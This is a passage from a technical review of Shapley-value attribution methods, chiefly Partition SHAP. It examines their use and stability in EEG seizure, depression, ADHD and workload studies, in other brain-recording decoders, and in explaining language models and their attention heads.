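Later tests could use trained networks and measure directly what they rely on. In a simulation, researchers can switch off one source in the brain, keep all the noise the same, and recalculate the voltage at every electrode. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) similarly adds a realistic lesion to brain scans and leaves every pixel outside it unchanged. The resulting change in the network's output would show how it responds to a change that could happen in a real brain, and researchers could check whether the attributions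 had predicted that response.

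## Attributions from models of real brain recordings

Real recordings have no planted signal and the detector is learned rather than written by hand, so researchers don't have known correct attributions to compare against. They can check whether attributions repeat across people and models, or whether they match what is already known about the brain. A detector that has learned something unexpected will probably fail the comparison with existing knowledge, even if its attributions are accurate.

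### Partition SHAP on a seizure detector

Published uses of Partition SHAP on brain recordings are rare. The clearest example is from Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks to recognise seizures in three EEG collections. They trained a separate network for each patient on all but one of that patient's recordings and tested it on the remaining one. Half of the test windows contained seizures, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

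| Collection | Cases | Channels | Accuracy | Seizures recognised | Non-seizures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 24 | 21 | 0.84 | 84% | 84% |
| Siena | 10 | 18 | 0.73 | 74% | 71% |
| Temple University Hospital | 21 | 18 | 0.64 | 69% | 58% |

The researchers explained only the seizure windows that the networks classified correctly, and set the depth of the tree so that each block would be one channel. But the tree works by halving, and neither channel count, 18 or 21, is a power of two. For some pairs of channels the procedure gave two values, and the researchers used the mean. If both channels in a pair received that mean, attributions of 0.20 and −0.16 would both have become 0.02. Opposite attributions are plausible because neighbouring channels in these recordings share an electrode with opposite signs. A tree with each channel as an indivisible block would have avoided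 the problem and would have needed 332 evaluations for 21 channels. The paper gives neither the baseline nor the evaluation budget, so readers cannot tell whether the software finished the tree.

The researchers then asked whether the channels with high attributions had anything visible in common. They computed 14 features of each channel, such as its standard deviation, entropy and how often it crosses zero, for the full signal and for three frequency bands, which gave 56 features. For each patient, they calculated the rank correlation between each feature and the channels' attributions, then did the same with LIME.

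Most correlations were below 0.3, which the researchers classed as negligible. In CHB-MIT, where the detectors were most accurate, none reached 0.5. Only five patients in the three collections had a correlation above that level:

| Patient | Detector's accuracy | Highest correlation, Partition SHAP | Highest correlation, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| PN05 | 0.54 | 0.55 | Below 0.5 |
| 1027 | 0.70 | 0.54 | Below 0.5 |
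| 4456 | 0.96 | 0.71 | Below 0.5 |
| 6904 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 6563 | 0.79 | Below 0.5 | 0.53 |

Patient 4456 was an exception. The detector was accurate, and channels with stronger activity between 12 and 25 cycles per second tended to get higher attributions. But the correlation did not reach 0.5 with LIME for the same detector, so the result depends on the explainer. Muscles also produce activity in this band, and a correlation cannot show whether the detector responded to muscle or brain activity. The study also covered about 6,000 combinations of 56 features, 55 cases and two explainers, so this exception could have arisen by chance.

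The mostly negligible correlations have at least three possible explanations, which the study cannot distinguish. The attributions may be poor because of the averaging, the baseline or an unfinished tree. The detectors may have learned an unexpected strategy, such as comparing the timing of two channels or responding to an artefact. Or the 56 features may be the wrong ones. Each describes a single channel, so none captures how closely two channels move together, which often changes during a seizure.

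The correlation can also miss a real relationship because, as the researchers point out, it detects only a steady rise or fall. If five channels in order of amplitude have attributions of 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the rank correlation is zero, although amplitude fully determines the attribution. Combining windows causes another problem, because equally large amplitudes in different windows can have very different attributions even when every attribution is correct. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when at least one channel has a large amplitude and 0 otherwise. A channel with a large amplitude gets all the credit if it is the only one in its window, but a tenth of the credit if there are ten.

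A hand-written detector would help distinguish between these explanations. If it added up the beta-band amplitude of every channel, its attributions should correlate with that feature. If they did not correlate, the attributions or the comparison would be at fault. If they did, the researchers could then replace the trained detectors' top-ranked channels with the same channels from a seizure-free window and check whether the output falls. The study had no such control, so it is weak evidence against Partition SHAP. It does show that a bar chart of channels, even from an accurate detector, may not help a neurologist find any recognisable sign of a seizure.

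### Five explainers on one depression model

Most EEG studies use Shapley estimators other than Partition SHAP. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used DeepSHAP to average DeepLift attributions over 40 baseline recordings. The researchers trained networks to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people, using two-second windows from 19 channels. They divided the participants into five folds and trained a new network for each. The networks classified 91% of the people correctly.

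They ranked the channels with DeepSHAP and four other methods, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of channel pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and GradCAM | 0.93 | 96.5% |
| Integrated Gradients and permutation | 0.89 | 94.5% |
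| GradCAM and permutation | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| DeepSHAP and the other methods | 0.36 to 0.44 | 68% to 72% |

Permutation importance swaps a channel's data between windows and measures how much the predicted probability falls. The fifth method, occlusion, sets quarter-second stretches of a channel to zero.

The agreement among the other methods is weaker evidence against DeepSHAP than it looks. GradCAM cannot distinguish electrodes well, so the researchers supplemented it with gradient × input, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The agreement with permutation is better evidence, because that method works quite differently. The researchers also gave DeepSHAP a different baseline from Integrated Gradients and applied it to a general sample of test windows, whereas they applied Integrated Gradients only to correctly recognised windows from the target class. Any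 of these differences could change a ranking. A masking-based estimate with whole channels as players would have been a useful check, and Partition SHAP could have supplied one with 268 evaluations per window.

Attributions varied widely between folds for every method. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 0.548 and 0.578, so a typical channel's attribution varied by more than half of its average. The paper correctly describes the methods as broadly comparable in this respect.

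The paper also measures how unequal the channels' attributions were, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all channels have the same attribution and close to 1 when one channel has nearly all of it. DeepSHAP had the lowest value, 0.185, so its attributions were the most even, although the paper describes them as the most concentrated. If 19 attributions rise in equal steps and have a Gini coefficient of 0.185, the highest is only about three times the lowest, and each step is about 6% of the average. With 58% variation between folds, the exact order of such channels means very little.

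Each fold changed both the trained network and the test participants, so this figure mixes model stability with data stability. Preprocessing probably also made the attributions less stable. It subtracted the average of all channels from each channel, and the theory of marginal attribution shows that this lets equally good networks differ without limit in the credit each channel receives.

Attributions to particular moments were even worse. The researchers looked for short events that mattered consistently, but the results were unstable across folds and people, so they reported only averages over time. Channels on the right side of the head repeatedly stood out in those averages. The researchers call this finding exploratory and do not claim to have found a marker of depression.

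### A stable input in an ADHD benchmark

In *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents*, Sanchis, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) found much steadier attributions in one of their tasks. Children with and without ADHD played computer games while wearing EEG electrodes. The models received features calculated from the recordings, such as the strength of a rhythm or the similarity between two channels, rather than raw voltages. For each training set, a statistical filter selected 64 of these features as the model's inputs.

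The researchers explained their models with interventional TreeSHAP, which computes marginal Shapley values exactly for models built from decision trees. They divided the children into five folds three times, so each modelling procedure had 15 fits. In a game about choosing robots, beta-band coherence between electrodes F4 and AF4 had the highest average attribution in all five procedures they examined. This coherence measures how consistently the two signals move together at those frequencies. The filter selected this feature in all 15 fits of each procedure, and it always ranked in the top ten, though its exact rank varied.

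The results were less consistent in the other game, where the leading features at the three levels tested survived the filter in only 8, 12 and 10 of the 15 fits. The models also predicted much less well. In the robot game, the best model had a 77% chance of scoring a random child with ADHD above a random child without it. In the other game, the best figures were about 60% and the typical model was close to guessing, so the models may have learned little that could be explained consistently.

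Sanchis and colleagues report both how often a feature was selected and its average attribution, because features with the same average can be selected at different rates. A feature with an attribution of 0.030 in 8 of 15 fits and zero in the rest has the same average, 0.016, as a feature with an attribution of 0.016 in every fit, but only the second is a dependable part of the procedure.

The 15 fits are not independent confirmations, because any two training sets within one division into folds share three quarters of their children, and all five procedures used the same recordings. The researchers chose which models to explain after seeing how well they predicted. They warn that correlated features can exchange attribution, and they checked the effect of changing the baseline in only five trial runs for the robot game. Data from a new group of children would provide a far better test.

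Even if the coherence feature reappears, its origin will be uncertain. F4 and AF4 are adjacent electrodes at the front of the scalp, and volume conduction brings the same signals to both. A tense forehead muscle could also raise their coherence without any change in how brain regions communicate. Sanchis and colleagues therefore recommend the feature for replication and make no claim about the mechanism of ADHD.

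### The workload ranking across people and sessions

*SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework* makes a stronger claim about data stability, calling its channel ranking consistent across people and sessions. However, the gap between the first and tenth channels is 0.000037, which is smaller than any of the ten standard deviations. The paper used SHAP's gradient explainer, which estimates SHAP values from a network's slopes at points between the input and baseline recordings.

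That comparison is enough to reject the claim that small standard deviations show a consistent ranking, but it does not prove that the ranking is arbitrary. The standard deviation measures how much the attribution varies between sessions. The average over many sessions is more precise than the attribution from any one session, and its uncertainty is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent observations.

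The study had 15 people with three sessions each. If the standard deviations describe these 45 sessions, we can estimate the standard error of the gap between O1, in first place, and PO4, in tenth:

| Assumption | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 sessions are independent | 0.000015 | 2.5 |
| A person's three sessions are all alike | 0.000026 | 1.4 |

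O1 probably has a higher average than PO4 under the first assumption, but the evidence for this is weak under the second. The truth is probably in between, because two sessions from one person resemble each other more than two sessions from different people. Both rows also depend on the assumption that the attributions of O1 and PO4 vary independently. The researchers could drop that assumption by subtracting PO4's attribution from O1's in each session, averaging the differences for each person, and calculating the standard error over the 15 people.

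No such refinement is likely to help separate channels that are next to each other in the ranking. The largest gap between neighbours, 0.000013, is between second-ranked P6 and third-ranked P7, and it is about half of its standard error even if all 45 sessions are independent. The top ten were also chosen from about 60 channels, and the channels that rank highest in a sample tend to have averages that are too high by chance.

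The standard deviation is the relevant figure for a single new session. If attributions vary roughly normally and independently, PO4 would rank above O1 in about 36% of sessions. A claim that is correct for the average person may therefore be unreliable for an individual.

Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Among the ten listed channels, P6 ranks first for high workload and eighth for low workload, while CP5 ranks last for high and fourth for low. An earlier plot, based on 50 test windows, highlights six channels (T8, PO3, PO8, O2, CP3 and Pz), but only PO8 and O2 are in the later top ten. Most of the channels in both lists are towards the back of the head, so a claim about that region has better support than a claim about any single electrode.

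### When an average describes few recordings

Averaging over many recordings can make a channel chart stable, but the chart may then describe few of the individual recordings. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues tested this in a 2022 workshop paper, *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems*, using recordings of people watching emotional film clips in three sessions. They used DeepLift, LRP, Integrated Gradients and two simpler gradient methods, so the results apply only indirectly to Shapley estimators.

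The researchers ran a deletion test, replacing parts of each input with zeros. When they ranked the parts separately for each recording, accuracy fell steeply with the three better methods, even in a session the network had not trained on. When they used the average ranking from the training session, accuracy fell much more slowly. Removing frequency bands in the average order lowered accuracy about as much as removing them at random. The paper shows curves for only one person, though the researchers say the others were similar.

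The network still performed well when only the most important part was kept and everything else was set to zero. This is partly expected, because the explainer had access to the network's answer and the test included only recordings with correct answers. Keeping the part that most favoured an answer therefore tended to preserve that answer.

Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026), in *Aggregating XAI-based explanations to identify spectral–spatial patterns*, reached a more favourable conclusion about averaged explanations. Their network distinguished 35 people with Alzheimer's disease from 28 people without it with 96% accuracy. They averaged LIME explanations over all recordings in each class and found that the resulting maps were stable across folds and that SHAP explanations strongly supported them. The maps matched the known slowing of brain rhythms in Alzheimer's disease.

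The two findings are compatible. Slower rhythms can be present throughout a patient's recording, so averaging reinforces them, whereas the signs of an emotion may differ between film clips. Averages can also be stable simply because training sets overlap, and in a seven-fold study most people appear in most of the training sets. An average map is the natural choice for finding what patients with a disease have in common, but a doctor who wants to know why the network flagged one patient needs that patient's explanation and needs to know how stable it is.

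### The same pattern with the opposite sign

Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, examined what changes when a network is retrained on the same recordings. They adapted LaBraM, a network pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG, to several tasks, training each version five times. They explained it with a form of LRP designed for its architecture.

One task, detecting heartbeats, served as a check on the explainer. Heartbeats leave a trace in EEG that is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. In every run, the attributions concentrated on Iz, the lowest electrode at the back of the head. A good detector would rely on that electrode, so the result is reassuring about the explainer.

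For a task about emotional arousal, the runs again highlighted nearly the same electrodes, but the signs sometimes reversed, so an electrode that counted towards high arousal in one run counted against it in another. Suppose one run gives two electrodes attributions of 0.2 and −0.1, and another gives them −0.2 and 0.1. The absolute values are identical, but the signs are opposite. These attributions would look stable in a study that reported only absolute values, even though whether activity at each electrode raises or lowers the prediction depends on the run.

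These networks were also barely better than guessing, with about 55% accuracy on balanced classes. The repeated pattern may still be real, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about movement-related brain areas in arousal. Either way, the result is a warning that a model that has learned very little can produce a stable map.

The most useful result came from a task in which attributions differed between runs. People clenched their left or right fist, or imagined doing so, after a marker appeared on the left or right of a screen. Of the five runs that fine-tuned the whole pretrained network, two exceeded 70% accuracy on new people, and the other three were close to chance. The unsuccessful networks relied mainly on electrodes near the eyes, which suggests that they were using eye movements towards the marker. The successful ones used electrodes at the sides of the head, although these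 also lie nearer to areas associated with eye movements than to the hand area. Averaging all five maps would have hidden this difference, which someone choosing a network needs to see.

### Looking for a known response to faces

Attributions from perception experiments can be compared with decades of earlier measurements. When people see a face, the voltage at the back and sides of the head dips after about 170 milliseconds, a response called the N170. The study that introduced the SHERPA method tested whether SHAP could find this response without prior information about where it occurs. It used recordings from 26 people who saw normal, blurred and scrambled faces, with 128 electrodes and 60 trials of each kind. A convolutional network learned to tell the three kinds apart with 64% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and SHAP's gradient explainer computed the attributions.

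Summed over all electrodes, importance peaked at 148 milliseconds for blurred faces, 156 for scrambled faces and 162 for normal ones, all within the usual range of 130 to 200 milliseconds. Normal faces had a second peak of about the same height at 293 milliseconds.

The location matched less well. The three most important electrodes were always in the middle of the back of the head. Researchers usually measure the N170 further out on either side and leave out the middle electrodes, because the difference between faces and other pictures is weaker there. SHERPA's time window, 136 to 176 milliseconds, also overlaps by only 11 milliseconds with the one the researchers had chosen by eye.

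The network also seems to have relied on something besides the N170. In the conventional analysis, blurred faces produced a weaker N170 than normal faces, but normal and scrambled faces produced practically identical responses. A network that can distinguish normal faces from scrambled ones must therefore be using more than the average size of this dip at the usual electrodes. The pictures also differ in contrast and fine detail, and the visual areas at the back of the head respond to both.

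So the experiment supports the claim that the network relied on early visual responses, and gives weaker support to the claim that SHAP rediscovered the N170. The relative heights of the peaks don't show how important each brain response is for the mental process, though the developers suggest that a peak twice as high means the response is twice as important. Peak height depends on how the network divides its output between inputs, and a second network could rely more on the later response and reverse the comparison.

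### Heart signals in an epilepsy classifier

A model may also receive signals that do not come from the brain. As noted earlier, *Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs* reports that 30.9% of attribution went to two heart channels. Its methods section describes SHAP values without naming the estimator.

The task was to classify where on the scalp an epileptic burst appeared, using five categories assigned by experts. Each channel contributed 26 calculated features, so the two heart channels supplied just under 10% of the inputs, but they received almost a third of the attributed importance. Adding the heart channels improved all eight classifiers in the comparison and raised the accuracy of the best one, CatBoost, from 86.9% to 93.3%.

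A heartbeat should not reveal much about where in the brain a burst occurs, but it can reveal whose recording it is. The researchers had divided the data by window, not by patient. Fifty-two patients supplied 2,514 four-second windows, about 48 each, so most patients probably had windows in both the training and test sets. If a patient's bursts usually appear in the same place, a classifier that recognises the patient's heartbeat can often guess the location. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, along with possible effects of sleep, medication, movement and recording conditions. They also say their results do not show that the classifier would work on new patients.

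They also trained the classifiers on all 29 available channels, including four from muscles. The heart channels' share then varied greatly between classifiers:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Heart channels' share of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 94.4% | 21.7% |
| LightGBM | 90.1% | 31.6% |
| XGBoost | 90.1% | 31.4% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 89.7% | 6.6% |
| Extra trees | 88.5% | 10.7% |
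| Logistic regression | 82.5% | 9.0% |

(The paper's figures for a single decision tree are almost all identical to those for XGBoost, which looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.)

LightGBM and linear discriminant analysis differ by one correct answer out of 252, but the heart channels' share of attribution is nearly five times as large in LightGBM. This is a clear case of low model stability in real recordings. With the heart channels added to the EEG, LightGBM got six more test windows right and linear discriminant analysis got five, so a signal's share of attribution does not measure how much a model gains from it.

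The share attributed to heart signals also depends on the other inputs. For CatBoost, it fell from 30.9% to 21.7% when the researchers added the eight remaining channels, while accuracy rose by about one percentage point. It is reasonable to conclude that CatBoost relies on heart signals, because the attributions and the change in accuracy both support that. The claim that heart signals account for a third of the decision would be unjustified, because that number would change with the list of inputs.

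The natural next test would be to split the data by patient. If the heart channels no longer helped, the model had most likely been using them to recognize individual patients. The attributions were useful here because they drew attention to a suspicious input, and they did not need to be precise to do that.

### Implants, magnetic recordings and brain scans

A search of arXiv, again without medical databases, found no study that applies Partition SHAP to magnetic recordings (MEG), recordings from electrodes inside the skull, or the firing of individual neurons. Several studies use related methods and show what Partition SHAP would add.

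The closest related work is *Brain2Text Decoding Model Reveals the Neural Mechanisms of Visual Semantic Processing* (2025), which explains a model that turns functional MRI scans into captions of the pictures people were looking at. The researchers treated nine brain regions as the players and masked a region by replacing its activity with the training-set average. Nine players have only 512 combinations, so it is practical to compute the full Shapley value without a tree. A tree would become useful if each region were divided into smaller parts.

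Their payoff was a score for how well the generated caption matched the picture, rather than the model's usual output, so the attributions show which regions improve performance. A region that improves some captions and worsens others by the same amount would have an average attribution of zero, even though the model relies on it for every picture.

*A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings* (2025) instead computes SHAP values for single voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, and then combines them into regions using an anatomical atlas. The final chart has the same form as one made by masking whole regions, but the combined values, like those of EEG channels grouped afterwards, lack the protection that a block's total has in Partition SHAP.

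*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) calculated Shapley values for each channel of a decoder that turns brain activity recorded by implanted electrodes into cursor movements and clicks. It averaged these values over 120 randomly chosen moments and then over the channels in each brain region. The description does not mention taking absolute values first. Without that step, positive and negative attributions in a linear decoder cancel over typical moments, so even the most influential channel averages about zero. Averaging over a region's channels also gives the average attribution per channel, not the region's total, so a region with many moderately useful electrodes can rank below one with a few very useful ones.

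Researchers who decode MEG often don't use Shapley values. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) uses permutation importance, which shuffles one channel or one period across trials and measures the loss of accuracy. This takes little compute and shows how much performance over a whole dataset depends on that channel or period, but it does not explain a single prediction. Correlated channels also make the results harder to interpret. According to the paper, a model may use two correlated signals when only one of them reflects the response to the stimulus. Conversely, if a decoder needs only one of two near-identical sensors, shuffling either one can change little, so both look unimportant. Shuffling them together would reveal that the decoder relies on the pair, as would masking them as one block in Partition SHAP.

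## Attributions for language models and their internal units

A language model's input can have thousands of interdependent parts, and, as with brain recordings, an explainer must replace the parts it masks with artificial substitutes. Most recent Shapley-based research on language models uses estimators other than Partition SHAP, but the SHAP library also applies Partition SHAP to text.

### Partition SHAP on a sentence

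Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. SHAP's text masker treats each token as a player and replaces masked tokens with a mask token, a placeholder that some models learn during training. If a model has no mask token, the masker inserts an ellipsis. It can also replace several masked tokens in a row with a single placeholder. The masker produces only one version of each masked text, so repeated runs should give the same attributions if the model is deterministic.

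The masker builds the tree by repeatedly joining neighbouring pieces of text, using a score that favours natural phrases. A Chinese programmer's walkthrough of an older release, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, prints the tree and the model's outputs for the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." Apart from the markers that the model adds at the start and end, the first split separates the praise from the insult. Converted to log-odds, where zero means a 50% chance that the review is positive, the outputs are:

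| Text kept | Log-odds of a positive review |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.69 |
| "What a great movie!" | 8.45 |
| "if you have no taste." | −3.03 |
| Whole sentence | 8.78 |

The praise raises the score by 9.14 when the insult is masked and by 11.81 when it is present, so its attribution is the average, 10.47. The insult lowers the score by 2.34 on its own but raises it by 0.33 when the praise is present, which averages to −1.00. The software split the praise further and left the insult whole:

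| Block | Attribution | Share for each token |
|---|---|---|
| "What a" | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| "great movie" | 7.79 | 3.89 |
| "!" | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "if you have no taste." | −1.00 | −0.17 |

"Movie" gets as much credit as "great" only because the tree paired them and the software did not split the pair. If the tree had paired "a" with "great" and the software had not split that pair, "a" would have shared the credit instead.

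Masking the insult in the full sentence lowers the score from 8.78 to 8.45, so the insult makes the model's output slightly more positive. Its negative attributions suggest the opposite, but the negative sign comes entirely from the artificial text in which the insult stands alone.

The output scale also affects attributions. The praise has about ten times as much influence as the insult in log-odds, but less than six times as much in probabilities. SHAP's *text plot* demonstration notebook uses log-odds, while ferret, a library that applies Partition SHAP to text classifiers, uses probabilities.

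Partition SHAP leaves larger blocks unsplit in longer texts. In one film review in SHAP's notebook, the largest attribution, 1.31, goes to a block of 82 tokens that includes both "insightful" and "pathetic", and each gets 0.016. Another review has an unsplit block of 157 tokens. The notebook also uses the `fixed_context` option, which here values each block only with its sibling present. If a review praises a film twice and either passage would be enough for a positive score, masking one passage changes little, so most of the credit stays on the block that contains both.

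Every block in SHAP's text tree is a continuous stretch of text. A language model can connect a name directly to a distant pronoun that refers to it, but the tree can group the two only together with everything in between. *SCAR* (2025) builds its tree from grammatical phrases instead. It uses the SHAP library to compute Owen values that divide a reward among the phrases of an answer while a language model learns from human preferences. A poor tree is more harmful in this setting because it can lead to the wrong words being rewarded, which changes what the model learns.

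### Turning an answer into a number

Unlike a sentiment classifier, a chatbot outputs text, which an explainer has to convert into a number. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from a prompt and measures how many distinctive words the new answer shares with the original. It tests every version of the prompt with one token missing, plus a random sample of other combinations. A token's attribution is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

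If the sample includes every combination, this formula essentially gives the Banzhaf value, which, unlike the Shapley value, weights all combinations equally. For the detector that needs channel C together with A or B, C has a Shapley value of 2/3 and a Banzhaf value of 3/4.

To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these received less importance than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to judge importance. Random scores, which should show no gap on average, still produced one of 0.017, so much of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise. Horovicz and Goldshmidt acknowledge that the scores vary between runs and leave a study of stability across models and input sizes to future work.

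Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how this affects the Shapley axioms. The Shapley formula adds the payoff of most groups in some places and subtracts it in others. If the software asks the model again each time, the payoffs may not cancel, so the attributions may not add up to the correct total.

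Storing each group's first answer and reusing it solves this problem and reduces the number of calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers can make the model look less random than it is. Storing the average score of several answers for each group would keep the total correct and reduce the noise.

Partition SHAP passes stored outputs down its tree, so its attributions add up correctly even when the language model's answers are random. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the answers were stable. Random variation can also change which block the software splits next.

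*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids random answers by measuring how probable the original answer is when parts of the prompt are masked. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it counts a change of wording as a change in the answer even if the meaning stays the same.

### Predicting the effect of missing text

Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" reverses the meaning, so the effect of "fails" depends on whether "never" is present. Shapley values divide this joint effect between the two words. SPEX instead fits a formula with separate terms for single words and for combinations of words. It assumes that only a few terms matter and uses an error-correcting code to select masks, so that it can find those terms without testing every combination.

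The researchers then masked random parts of each text 10,000 times and checked how well each explanation predicted the output. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Text | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
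| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Kernel SHAP's negative scores do not prove that it estimated the Shapley values badly, because Shapley values divide up one output and can predict the others poorly. Suppose a model outputs 1 if four words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's exact Shapley value is 1/4, so adding up the values predicts 0.75 when three of the words are present, although the output is 0. Over all combinations of the four words, the exact values score −3.3.

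The comparison did not include Partition SHAP. Finishing its tree takes more model calls than SPEX for long texts:

| Words | Partition SHAP, balanced tree | SPEX | ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,924 | 31,488 | 1,792 to 7,168 |
| 256 | 43,692 | 35,328 | 4,096 to 16,384 |
| 512 | 174,764 | 39,168 | 9,216 to 36,864 |

The Partition SHAP calls give exact Owen values, whereas the other two methods give approximations. The ProxySPEX figures are based on the range of budgets tested in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Butler and colleagues noticed that when a combination of words matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns efficiently, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to imitate the language model's response to masking and then extracts the important terms. It predicted outputs about as well as SPEX with roughly a tenth of the calls.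 *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) added a correction for the errors that remain in the trees' predictions. The resulting method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX with both small and large budgets, and it can handle thousands of features.

An imitation of this kind could also reduce the compute needed to test setting stability. Once it is built, an analyst can compute Owen values under a hundred different trees without calling the language model again. The imitation's errors would affect the results, so the analyst should recheck any important difference on the real model.

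Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study GPT-4o mini's errors on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and nobody needed to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful combination of those two words with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model may have learned the original puzzle too rigidly. One test would be to describe the same situation in other words and check whether the error disappears.

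For questions about several articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences people marked as necessary than competing methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the human annotations are a flat list, whereas SPEX reports combinations. The annotations also identify what a reader needs to answer the question, but a model may use something else, such as a fact it memorised in training.

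Using a simpler substitute for the model can also make exact attribution feasible. *TokenShapley* (2025) replaces the language model with a system that looks up similar passages, then computes exact Shapley values for that system. These values describe the language model only if the two behave alike.

### Stability across runs, wording and training

Few studies have measured stability directly. *Shapley in Context* (2026) repeatedly computed attributions for financial text about three companies, using a language model whose answers could vary, and measured how far each feature's rank moved from its rank in the average explanation. Features with clearly different attributions kept their order, while those with similar attributions sometimes swapped places, as in the brain recordings.

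Scoring larger units may make attributions more stable. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found in *More Than Words* that SHAP explanations of text varied between runs and that scoring whole sentences could reduce this variation. As with whole EEG channels, this loses detail, because a sentence's total score does not show which word mattered.

Paraphrasing tests a kind of stability with no close equivalent in EEG, because an editor can change most of the tokens and keep the meaning. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) compared a consistency score for SHAP explanations of original and paraphrased film reviews:

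| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | −14% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | −10% |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | −23% |

The score fell for all three models, but it differed far more between models than between the two versions of the text. A paraphrase also gives Partition SHAP a new tree, so an analyst who wants to isolate the effect of wording should compare blocks with the same meaning, such as whole clauses.

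In a small test, *The Attribution Impossibility* compares ten copies of DistilBERT with slightly altered attention weights, ranking the tokens in each sentence by how much attention they received. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.64, and 88% of neighbouring pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. When the copies differed through ordinary fine-tuning instead, only 14.5% of pairs were unstable, so random changes to the weights probably exaggerate the instability. The scores measure attention, not Shapley values, so the test is only indirect evidence about SHAP.

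### Neurons and attention heads as players

The players can also be parts of the model. Masking a part then means replacing its output, usually with zero, while leaving the input intact. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) gave an early example in *Neuron Shapley*, applying this to the filters, or pattern detectors, in the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values destroyed the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They also used the method to find filters responsible for biased predictions in face recognition, and suggest removing them as a quick repair.

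In language models, the players are often attention heads, which move information between tokens. They can also be single neurons or learned features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract with a second network. These units are numerous and correlated, since many of them read the same signals and can carry the same information. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete account of $n$ parts requires $2^n$ runs, and that faster gradient-based estimates can be unreliable. GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, has 144 attention heads, so a complete account would take about $2\times10^{43}$ runs, compared with 15,020 for a balanced tree.

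A tree based on the order of the layers would separate heads that work together, because a head often works with heads in later layers. Butler and colleagues measured combinations of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using three neighbouring layers at a time. Combinations mattered more in the deeper layers, especially those within a single layer. This supports grouping the deeper heads by layer, although the experiment could not detect combinations of heads in distant layers.

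The researchers then used the attributions to decide which heads to remove. The payoff was the model's accuracy on a set of history questions with some heads set to zero. They kept the heads that were most important according to ProxySPEX and tested the reduced model on new questions. It was more accurate than models reduced using single-head scores and the best of 5,000 random selections.

This is good evidence that the attributions predict the effect of removing heads. However, the attributions came from runs with heads set to zero, so the baseline problem remains, and the test cannot show whether zero is a suitable stand-in for a head's output. If a head's output varies only slightly around 5, setting it to zero removes both the information in that variation and a constant that later layers depend on.

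### Checking against direct intervention

Researchers can also test an attribution by changing the unit directly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes ablation, which replaces a unit's output with zero or an average, from patching, which inserts the output the unit produced for a different prompt. The survey describes this approach as rigorously causal but computationally intensive.

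Ablation and patching can give different results for the same head. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranked heads by how strongly they pushed the output towards one of two answers, then ablated and patched the top-ranked heads. It warns that patching can change the response even when other parts of the model compensate for ablation. For example, two heads might both signal that most of the evidence favours "yes", with either signal enough to produce that answer. Ablating one head leaves the other's signal, so the answer stays the same. Patching in a "no" signal creates a conflict that can change the answer. Each head still has a Shapley value of half of their combined effect.

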